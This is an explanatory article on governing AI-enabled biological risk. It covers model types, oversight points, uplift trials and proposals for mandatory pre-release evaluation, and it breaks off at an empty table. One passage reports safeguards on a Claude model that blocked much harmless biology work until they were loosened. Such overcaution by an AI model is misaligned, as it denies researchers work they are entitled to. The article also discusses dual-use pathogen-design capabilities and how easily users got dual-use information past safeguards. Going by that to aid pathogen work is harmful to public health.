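# Biosecurity governance for AI: proposals for joint oversight by AI companies, biotech firms and regulators

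## Biological AI, biosecurity and the parties to oversight

Biosecurity governance for AI covers the laws, funding conditions, company policies and technical checks that aim to stop AI systems from helping someone make a dangerous virus, bacterium or other pathogen. Rules for risky biology go back to the 1970s and were written for scientists working with living material in a lab. Part of that work has since moved onto computers. An AI model can now generate the sequence of a protein that nobody has found in nature, or of a whole genome (the complete DNA of an organism), and a company in another country can make the molecule from that sequence.

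The same tools also speed up medical research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic researchers used protein models to predict which variants would thrive or escape immunity, and to develop vaccines and treatments faster. Any rule strict enough to stop an attacker may also slow such research.

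### Three kinds of AI system

General-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT learn from broad data, and people use them for many tasks, including biology. A biologist might use one to summarise papers, plan an experiment or work out why an experiment failed.

A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and makes predictions about molecules or designs new ones. Evo 2 is a current example. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from every domain of life. It predicts what comes next in a stretch of DNA, much as a text model continues a sentence, and can generate sequences on the scale of a million letters.

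An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools and sometimes laboratory equipment. Developers usually build one by adding software ("scaffolding") that gives a general-purpose model memory and access to other programs. CRISPR-GPT, an agent for gene editing, plans experiments, designs the guide molecules that direct the editing tool to its target in the genome, and writes laboratory protocols. Junior researchers have used it to make successful edits.

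In practice people combine the three. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes projects that put a chat interface in front of protein-design software so that less experienced users can run it. It also describes general-purpose models that direct laboratory robots. Definitions of the categories vary too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts Evo 2 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks. A law about "general-purpose AI" may therefore cover or miss a DNA model such as Evo 2, depending on how its drafters define the term.

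Developers can train Claude or GPT to refuse a dangerous request, but Evo 2 takes in a string of DNA letters with no stated purpose, so there is no request to refuse. Chan and colleagues conclude that safety for biological models therefore depends more on controls outside the model, such as the choice of training data, limits on access and checks on the output.

### Weights and access

How much control a developer keeps over a model after release depends on who has a copy of its weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone with a copy of them has the model.

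A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people query the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs call it. The developer can then log what users ask, block some requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights for download, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in private and train it further on their own data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that releasing such open-weight models helps researchers with few resources, but that the developer cannot recall a model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Managed access is an intermediate option in which the developer gives the tool only to users who meet certain criteria, which are stricter for riskier tools.

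Biological AI tools are often released openly. Chan and colleagues cite an index of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, which examines 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that developers often release tools openly by default, without first weighing the risk, and the figures seem to support that reading.

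### Biosecurity, biosafety and dual use

Biosecurity covers measures against the deliberate misuse of biology, while biosafety covers measures against accidents and unintended harm. Locking a freezer to keep a thief away from a virus sample is a biosecurity measure, and using a ventilated cabinet to protect the technician from the virus is a biosafety measure. Many measures serve both purposes. But biosafety rules can count on a good deal of cooperation, since researchers do not want to infect themselves, whereas biosecurity rules have to work on people who are trying to get round them.

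Something is dual-use if it can be used for both benefit and harm. For example, scientists have measured how mutations in the coronavirus's spike protein affect its ability to escape immunity. Those measurements help forecasters judge which variants will spread, but the same kind of knowledge would also interest someone who wanted a virus to escape immunity. Far too much of biology is dual-use in this loose sense to police it all, so US policy has singled out "dual-use research of concern", which Pannu and colleagues describe as work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health on a broad scale.

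### From a design on a screen to a living organism

Suppose a team wants a new bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria but not human cells. Other scientists have gathered sequence data, and a developer has trained a model on them. The team prompts the model for candidate genomes and picks the promising ones. These designs exist only as information until the team sends them to a synthesis provider, a company that makes DNA or RNA to order, and receives physical DNA. In the laboratory, living cells take up the DNA and read it, and if the design is sound they produce the virus. The team tests the result and uses what it learns to improve the next design.

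Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete bacteriophage genomes modelled on a small, well-studied phage, and 16 of them worked in laboratory tests. When Chan and colleagues wrote their review in September 2026, nobody had published a comparable result for a new human pathogen.

Someone could exercise control at five points along this path. The first is the training data. For instance, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that data may be an especially good place to act, because AI keeps getting easier to obtain while biological data remain expensive and require expertise to produce. This argument applies most to functional data, which link a sequence to what it does, such as how well a virus variant spreads. Pannu and colleagues identify the shortage of such data as a barrier to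 more capable models.

The developer controls the next point, the model itself, and can test it for dangerous abilities before release or keep the weights private. The user is the point after that. Whoever runs the server can ask who wants access and why, and can watch for misuse afterwards, but nobody can do either with a downloaded model.

A design becomes physical when its DNA is ordered and made. The provider can compare the sequence with known hazards and verify the customer's identity, though benchtop machines that make DNA inside the laboratory complicate these checks. The laboratory is the last point of oversight, where a safety committee can reject an experiment and the operator of an automated facility can require human approval before a critical step.

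Controls on data and models affect everyone who uses the technology, nearly all of whom mean no harm. Controls on orders and laboratories affect fewer people and work regardless of which model someone used, if any. But they apply late in the process, so few safeguards remain if they fail.

### Who can see and stop what

No single organisation holds all five points. Chan and colleagues assign duties to eight kinds of actor, from model developers to public-health agencies. Regrouped around the parties that proposals for shared oversight usually address, the division looks roughly like this:

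| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Questions, answers and tool use on their own servers | A conversation, an account, a model release | DNA orders and laboratory work |
| Academic model builders | Training data, test results | Use of risky data in training, open release | Nearly all use after the weights are public |
| Biotech and pharmaceutical firms | Their own staff, data, models and experiments | Internal projects, sharing of their data | Work at other firms |
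| Synthesis providers | The sequence and the customer | The shipment | The customer's earlier use of AI, orders placed elsewhere |
| Funders | Research proposals, before work starts | The money | Work that someone else pays for |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them inspect or obliges others to report | Unlawful activity, through penalties or prosecution | Activity that no law covers |

Biotech and pharmaceutical firms are a difficult case because one firm may train its own models, rent someone else's, order DNA and run the laboratory. Such a firm is the only party in the table that can follow a project from start to finish. Its staff are also insiders, whom Chan and colleagues treat as a distinct risk because they can get past identity checks and monitoring designed for outsiders.

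Everyone else has only a partial view. An AI company may notice a worrying series of questions and close the account, but never learn whether the same person later ordered DNA. The synthesis provider has the person's name and order but doesn't know about the questions. Proposals for joint oversight try to address this gap by having AI companies, biotech firms and public authorities share information, standards or decisions about biological risk.

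The general idea has supporters in several sectors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a call for governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop safeguards together. The signatories of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* include people from Anthropic, the synthesis provider Twist Bioscience, the funder Sentinel Bio and many universities. They signed as individuals, so the statement does not commit their employers.

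Academics take part as advocates as well as model builders, and one of their main outlets is the Policy Forum, a section of the journal *Science* for policy arguments. Articles there may express opinions if they acknowledge other views, and outside reviewers read many of them before publication. In *Engaging policy in science writing*, Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts reviewed all 220 Policy Forum articles from 2011 to 2015. About 60% stated a policy position or proposal, and slightly under 27% also specified who should act and how. A Policy Forum proposal is therefore its authors' argument, not an experimental finding or the journal's position. Two such articles matter for biological AI, one from 2024 on testing models before release and one from 2026 on controlling pathogen data.

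### Rules older than AI

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them. They agreed to match containment to risk: low-risk experiments needed only ordinary precautions, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the world's biomedical research, based its first guidelines on these recommendations in 1976.

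Asilomar is often treated as the model of scientists governing themselves, but its organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The resulting agreement covered only biosafety, and the people who made it wanted to avoid accidents.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no system for verifying that they comply. The ban depends on purpose, so a state may grow a pathogen to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The treaty does not outlaw particular tools, and it leaves each government to control private actors through its own laws.

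The United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Agencies have instead relied on grant agreements, under which an institution can lose its federal research money if it breaks the safety rules. *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a White House executive order issued in May, sets the penalty at immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal life-science grants. A start-up funded by venture capital is not bound by these conditions because it has no federal grant. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous microbes and toxins, and also covers privately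 funded laboratories.

In August 2026, NIH released for comment a draft biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. The policy would cover all research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects NIH does not fund. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH also asks how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions outside its reach, which implies that it cannot compel them to comply.

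Rules on dual-use research have the same limit. The government wrote a new policy in 2024, but the 2025 executive order called for its replacement the day before it was due to take effect. The replacement, released on 20 July 2026, works by prohibiting federal funding, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the two prohibited categories: "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible with potentially serious consequences for society, and certain research abroad. The 2025 order had also told officials to draw up a strategy for research without federal funding and to ask Congress for any powers they lacked. But the rules for DNA orders that followed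 in November 2026 again apply only to recipients of federal research money, a gap that NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticizes.

Under the July policy, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects, Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. A company that trains a biological model on published sequences with private money needs no federal grant and handles no listed microbe, so neither the funding conditions nor the Select Agent Program gives the government authority over what the company builds or releases.

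## How much AI adds to biological risk, and whether rules should wait for proof

US rules largely don't cover privately built models, but this gap matters only if the models add to the existing danger. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does a task with AI than with other resources, such as search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. A model that reproduces a dangerous procedure gives no uplift to someone who could easily have found the same text online. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group that works without AI.

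A capability of concern is a model ability that could substantially help cause large-scale biological harm, such as a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues based their list of these capabilities on the kinds of laboratory research that US policy already treated as hazardous. They want testers to start with abilities that could enable, speed up or simplify making an agent that spreads from host to host. A toxin can kill many people, but it harms only those exposed to it. They also define the capabilities by what a model can do rather than by pathogen, because a list of pathogens would miss an altered organism that nobody had thought to include.

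Someone who says that AI raises biological risk may mean any of three things. AI might help a novice make a known pathogen. It might help a trained biologist work faster or in an unfamiliar field. Or it might make possible a pathogen worse than any that exists now. People often merge these claims, though evidence for one has little bearing on the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes risk thresholds that follow a similar division. The lower threshold is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The upper threshold is the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

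### Help for novices

Early controlled studies found that AI gave would-be attackers little extra help. In January 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published the final results of a red-team exercise in which 15 teams played attackers planning a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a general-purpose AI model as well. The plans made with AI were not significantly more viable (p = 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time). RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. The study is now mostly of historical interest because it tested models from summer 2023 and, with 15 teams, could have detected only a large effect.

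The largest trial in a physical laboratory came two years later. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

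Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with the individual steps. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from lowering the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

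Too few people succeeded for the headline result to show that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished than they expected. This left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The pooled estimate is probably a fairer summary, though the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data.

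Models of the same generation helped novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts also took, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The groups were small, with 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from technical ones.

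A lack of manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply, may explain less of the difference between the two studies than it first appears. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risk, re-examined one of the core laboratory tasks, which was to assemble DNA from a set of supplied pieces. Choosing the right pieces needs only a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so manual skill seemed to be the problem. The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method. On that count, the success rate at the bench was 41% rather than 21%.

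Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable but uncertain, since the people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway.

More recent assessments of how much AI helps novices disagree. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which people with a little scientific training wrote attack plans with or without help from an unreleased model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model's help. The study confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Anthropic judges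 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. The Amazon study covered only written plans, and Anthropic's conclusion is a company's judgement from many tests rather than the result of a single trial. Repeating the 2025 laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than either.

### Help for experts

Trained biologists have laboratory skills that novices lack, and they can tell when a model is wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may therefore gain more from AI than complete beginners, and that specialists in a neighbouring field can use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists in the exact field mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. But the larger trials have concentrated on novices, so the evidence about experts comes mainly from tests of the models and from demonstrations.

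SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an OpenAI model from June 2026 that outscored every human expert on all four of the group's knowledge tests. On one of them, which tests niche knowledge that only a few specialists have, it scored 68%, about nine points above the previous model. It could also rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, recovering 82% of the original performance on average. SecureBio's own scientists found that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, though it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. They had no comparison group, so they could not measure how large the uplift was.

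High scores also mean less than they used to. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk are saturated, which means the leading models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate them. Even a good test measures knowledge or skill on a set task, not the probability of an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model still has weaknesses that limit how well it can stand in for scarce human experts. The company therefore places it above the lower threshold but below the upper one.

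Protein design provides more direct evidence, because a laboratory can check whether the designs work. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and designing a small protein that does this used to take specialists weeks or months. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving Claude models 15 targets and leaving them to work with almost no human help after the first prompt. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 of the designs, and 354 attached to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15. Between 22% and 35% of designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with 10 to 15% in a typical project today. Claude produced the designs by running specialist biological AI models, with a large computing budget, and choosing among their results.

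OpenAI's GPT-6.2 relied less on specialist models. It designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins by reasoning and writing code, though specialist models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which candidates to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports evidence that designs bound to all five targets. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) worked, compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model. In a second experiment, which redesigned parts of existing antibodies and similar molecules, about two-thirds of the new versions still bound to their targets.

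Designing a protein that attaches to a target is an early step towards making a drug, and it is very far from making a pathogen. But these results show that general-purpose models can now carry out, or at least direct, specialist design work that needed trained people until recently. A law that covers only biological AI models would therefore miss general-purpose models that do part of the same work.

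### Worse pathogens

In 2025, King and colleagues used Evo and Evo 2 to generate the genomes of 16 working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), which is the best evidence that AI can design something that replicates. This was a harder test than designing a single protein, because a virus works only if its genes work together. Chan and colleagues call it an important step from designing parts towards designing living systems. They also cite later work finding that Evo 2's working phage genomes stayed close to known ones.

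The experiment provides much less evidence about human disease. Chan and colleagues treat designing a protein, writing a genome, producing a working organism and producing a dangerous one as separate achievements. A pathogen able to cause a pandemic would have to replicate well in people, spread between them and get past their immune defences, and writing a novel sequence does not demonstrate that a model can produce any of these traits. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues listed examples of capabilities of concern and judged that researchers had fully achieved and validated only one.

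Final proof is also hard to get because the only conclusive test of whether a model can design a pandemic virus is to build the virus. Pannu and colleagues point out that even validating less extreme designs carries a risk of accidents, which is why the US government has asked for tests that use harmless substitutes. These tests are safer, but it remains debatable whether success with a harmless organism would carry over to a dangerous one.

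### The argument for acting before proof

The evidence on how much AI adds to biological risk is good for computer work, thin for lab work and nearly absent for new human pathogens. People who want rules now argue that waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the harm could be very severe, AI is improving fast, rules take a long time to make, and nobody can take back a model after its release.

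The severity of a pandemic is hard to dispute after COVID-19, but the expected harm that AI adds also depends on how likely an attack would be without it. Suppose that a deliberate pandemic would kill 10 million people and had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year without AI. If AI made it 1.4 times as likely, the expected toll would rise by 4,000 deaths a year. If the original chance were one in a million, the rise would be four deaths a year. These figures are invented, and Hong's 1.4 describes success at a laboratory task, not the likelihood of an attack. The thousandfold difference between the two results comes entirely from the chance of an attack without AI, which no uplift trial measures. The first premise therefore supports paying attention to pandemics in particular, but it cannot by itself justify any given restriction.

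Fast progress has the most support of the four. SecureBio's dashboard covers more than three years of results from nine AI companies, and the leading models have passed the human-expert scores and are still improving. The protein results suggest that some of this progress carries over into the laboratory, but it is still uncertain whether it extends to novices doing lab work.

It is also plausible that rule-making is slow, since the United States took 14 months to replace its policy on dual-use research after ordering a new one. Evidence about uplift also arrives slowly. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis of the transcripts followed in November. A government that waits for this kind of proof will be judging models that are a year or more out of date.

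A model's release is irreversible only if its weights are public, since a developer can still restrict or withdraw a model it hosts. The argument for making rules before there is proof is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. It also applies to hazardous data, which nobody can recall once it is published.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that most people will lack the hands-on skill to do harm, even with a chatbot's help. The 2025 trial lends this some support. Fewer than 7% of people in either group finished the core tasks, even with a laboratory provided, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

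Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge", meaning skill that is hard to write down, covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a supervisor, but that diagnosing a failure no manual describes takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

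Hong's data partly fit this. More than half the people without AI grew cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard for beginners. But nearly everyone failed at the more complex tasks, even with eight weeks to try, which makes it harder to believe that basic skills are enough. Hands-on skill still seems to be a barrier, though automation may lower it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments with DNA. People still had to build the lab, prepare its chemicals and deal with some equipment failures, and Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it.

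In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis argued in 2025 that framing biological AI as dual use leads governments to concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes and to treat the benefits only as something to damage as little as possible. They want governments to pursue the benefits actively, for instance by paying for AI research on new antibiotics and very rare diseases, where companies have too little incentive to invest. They also propose public programmes to train people in both biology and computing.

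This is a useful correction, and it is compatible with early rules. Lu and Lewis support reducing risk alongside these investments. They suggest that governments could pay for shared safety tests and then require developers to use them, which would spare small developers the cost of designing their own. Their argument does imply that an estimate of a rule's downsides must include the treatments it would delay or prevent.

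Some of these drawbacks are already visible. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The aim was to stop blocking harmless work, which suggests that the original safeguards had blocked a good deal of it. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. So did protein design, as Anthropic acknowledged when it published its results later that month. Scientists without special access therefore could not use Fable 5 to try to match the company's success with 14 targets.

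The evidence seems to justify measures that impose little burden and that a government can reverse, such as testing models and reporting the results, without waiting for proof of harm. It does not justify treating every capable biology tool as a weapon. The case for caution is stronger before an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of a model with a capability of concern. Broad limits on what ordinary researchers may do need better evidence, because they are certain to impose burdens, mostly on people who mean no harm. Pannu and colleagues likewise want evaluators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax". They recommend deciding in advance what result would be unacceptable and what would happen next, so that a developer cannot change the threshold after seeing the score.

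### Misuse or accidents

Nearly all of this debate is about deliberate attacks. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that accidents deserve more attention. Laboratory accidents have long occurred in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI is likely to increase how many people do advanced biology and how many experiments they run, so there may be more accidents.

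GovAI is particularly concerned about a "gray zone" of hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers who work with dangerous materials at the edge of the usual safety systems or outside them. A model that helps an amateur get further through a procedure may also leave them handling materials they don't know how to contain. But a model that explains safe practice well could make each experiment less risky. GovAI's summary includes no estimate of which effect is larger.

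It proposes four measures to start with:

- Users would need proof of biosafety training or standards before getting managed access to models with high-risk biological capabilities.
- A central registry would collect reports of accidents and near misses that involve AI.
- Insurers, funders and investors would check a laboratory's safety standards before backing it.
- Automated laboratories would have containment standards and rules for when an experiment must stop for human review.

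Checks by insurers and investors could reach the privately funded companies that federal grant conditions don't cover. Making access to AI models conditional on biosafety standards would do nothing about models that anyone can download.

GovAI's priorities are easier to reconcile with those of Pannu and colleagues than they first appear. Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first and accept that this gives less weight to common but smaller accidents, while GovAI itself describes laboratory accidents as more frequent than deliberate misuse but usually less severe. A virus that spreads easily between people is just as dangerous if it escapes by accident as if someone releases it deliberately. Overseers could therefore use pandemic potential to decide which work needs the closest attention, then guard that work against both accidents and misuse. Ordinary laboratory safety rules would still cover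 minor accidents.

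## Mandatory evaluation of biological models before release

A test that finds a dangerous ability comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights. The best-known proposal for biological AI models therefore calls for testing before release. *AI and biosecurity*, a Policy Forum by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues published in *Science* in August 2024, called on national governments to require that models be evaluated for capabilities of concern before others get access to them. The requirement would cover only the most advanced biological models, regardless of who funded them.

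### The voluntary commitments

The proposal was partly a response to a promise scientists had made a few months earlier. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. The discussions led to a statement, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The statement appeared in March 2024 as *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) and is usually called Responsible AI x Biodesign. By April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design, and Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, two of the scientists behind Evo 2.

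The signatories made ten commitments, including to buy DNA only from providers that screen orders, to report concerning research, and to "continuously evaluate" their software and try to reduce any meaningful risks. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the commitment on evaluation as one to evaluate models before release, but the statement lists testing before release only as a possible way to carry it out, and each signatory may choose what is appropriate. The statement doesn't assign anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking a commitment.

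Much of the follow-up has concerned screening DNA orders and advising on policy. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, a signatory, led a study showing that protein-design tools can strain the screening of DNA orders and that early warning helps defenders improve it, according to Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*. A January 2025 workshop that built on the commitments published recommended actions for scientists, policy practitioners and funders in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, a former director of the institute also co-chaired a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity.

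Few developers of biological AI models appear to test them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 2.5% came with a documented risk assessment, such as a consultation with biosecurity experts, and 2.3% with a test of whether the model could do something dangerous. Most of these were leading general-purpose models. Among the more than 1,100 other models, there were only about 12 risk assessments and nine tests, with Evo 2 one of the few exceptions.

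These figures probably understate how careful the field is. Many of the models are narrow tools that hardly need a risk assessment, and some developers may have done one without writing it up. The database also doesn't separate signatories from non-signatories. Still, the numbers would be much higher if pre-release testing had become a normal part of publishing a biological model.

### The case for a legal requirement

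Bloomfield and colleagues point out that nobody relies on a scientist's promise alone when an experiment involves human subjects or live Ebola virus. They think promises are even less reliable for biological models, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model builders rarely have biosecurity expertise, and there is no standard way to assess the risk. They also want the rules to cover private companies, to which federal funding conditions mostly don't apply. They cite the Food and Drug Administration as a precedent, since it requires drug trials to meet ethical standards if they are used to support a medicine's approval.

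Some protein designers see less need for rules on models. Scientists associated with Rosetta Commons, a research community that develops protein-modelling software, sent a comment to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that was then designing tests for AI models. As Rosetta Commons (2025) summarises it, the comment argued that there is little empirical evidence about the risks of purely computational research. A designed molecule can harm someone only after it has been made, so the scientists wanted the government to prioritise screening DNA orders. They also warned that even non-binding guidance can change what researchers do by creating incentives and precedents.

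Bloomfield and colleagues also strongly support compulsory screening, but they expect some dangerous orders to get past it. Testing models would produce some of the evidence that Rosetta Commons wants, so the lack of evidence is partly a reason for mandatory evaluation. It is a stronger objection to restricting models than to testing them.

### How the scheme would work

A model would need an evaluation if it met either of two conditions:

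- **The compute rule** would cover a model trained with very large computing resources on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) as an example.
- **The sensitive-data rule** would cover a model trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible. Their example is new data linking a virus's genes to traits that would let it cause a pandemic.

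Regulators could revise these conditions, within limits, as the technology changed. Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw that regulators might need to add models that can run laboratory experiments by themselves, even if those models were not trained on biological data. They may need to do so soon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI companies, treats AI agents' use of biological design tools as a separate risk to assess. An agent built on a general-purpose model could direct a small protein-design model, and both could fall outside the definition even though they would be more capable together than either is alone.

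In the United States, a federal agency would have the power to send a covered model for independent evaluation and, if necessary, to impose safety measures. Evaluators would assess whether the model could plausibly make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity and medical treatment. The agency would need enough funding to work quickly.

For abilities too dangerous to test directly, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest harmless proxies. For instance, evaluators could check whether AI-controlled robots can make a benign pathogen from scratch without human help. The score might be the percentage of steps that the AI fully automated, and officials would set the threshold before testing. They would presume that the model should be open and restrict it only if the results justified doing so, for example by requiring the developer to keep the weights private and offer access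 through an API. Bloomfield and colleagues expected the models of 2024 to pass.

The robot example works well for laboratory automation but offers little guidance on a model that only designs sequences. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024), John Halstead of GovAI observed that testers who question a chatbot mostly look for dangerous information that experts already have, whereas testing a biological model may create information that nobody had before. Evaluators can avoid this by asking the model only about viruses whose properties scientists have already measured, though that leaves some doubt about how it would perform on a new virus.

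### What the compute threshold would catch

Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (weight) per token (a unit of training data, which for Evo 2 is one DNA letter). About two of the six are used to make a prediction and four to calculate how to correct the model. Developers still rely on this approximation, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data for language models, calls it standard.

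Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. Its developer gives the amount of training data as more than 9.3 trillion tokens in Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The calculation is therefore:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Evo 2, the largest fully open biological model, was trained with about one forty-fifth of the suggested threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This figure may be somewhat off because Evo 2 isn't built quite like a standard language model, but it is very unlikely to be off by a factor of 45. The sensitive-data rule would probably not have applied either, because the developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. A law that used the example threshold would therefore probably have let them release the model without testing it.

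Bloomfield and colleagues took the figure of 10²⁶ from the White House executive order on AI of October 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025. But for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the order set a separate threshold of 10²³, 1,000 times lower. Developers of models above that threshold had to report their plans and safety measures to the government, but did not need permission to release a model. Evo 2 would have been about 22 times over the threshold for biological models.

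The same rule gives these results for other models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10²³ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
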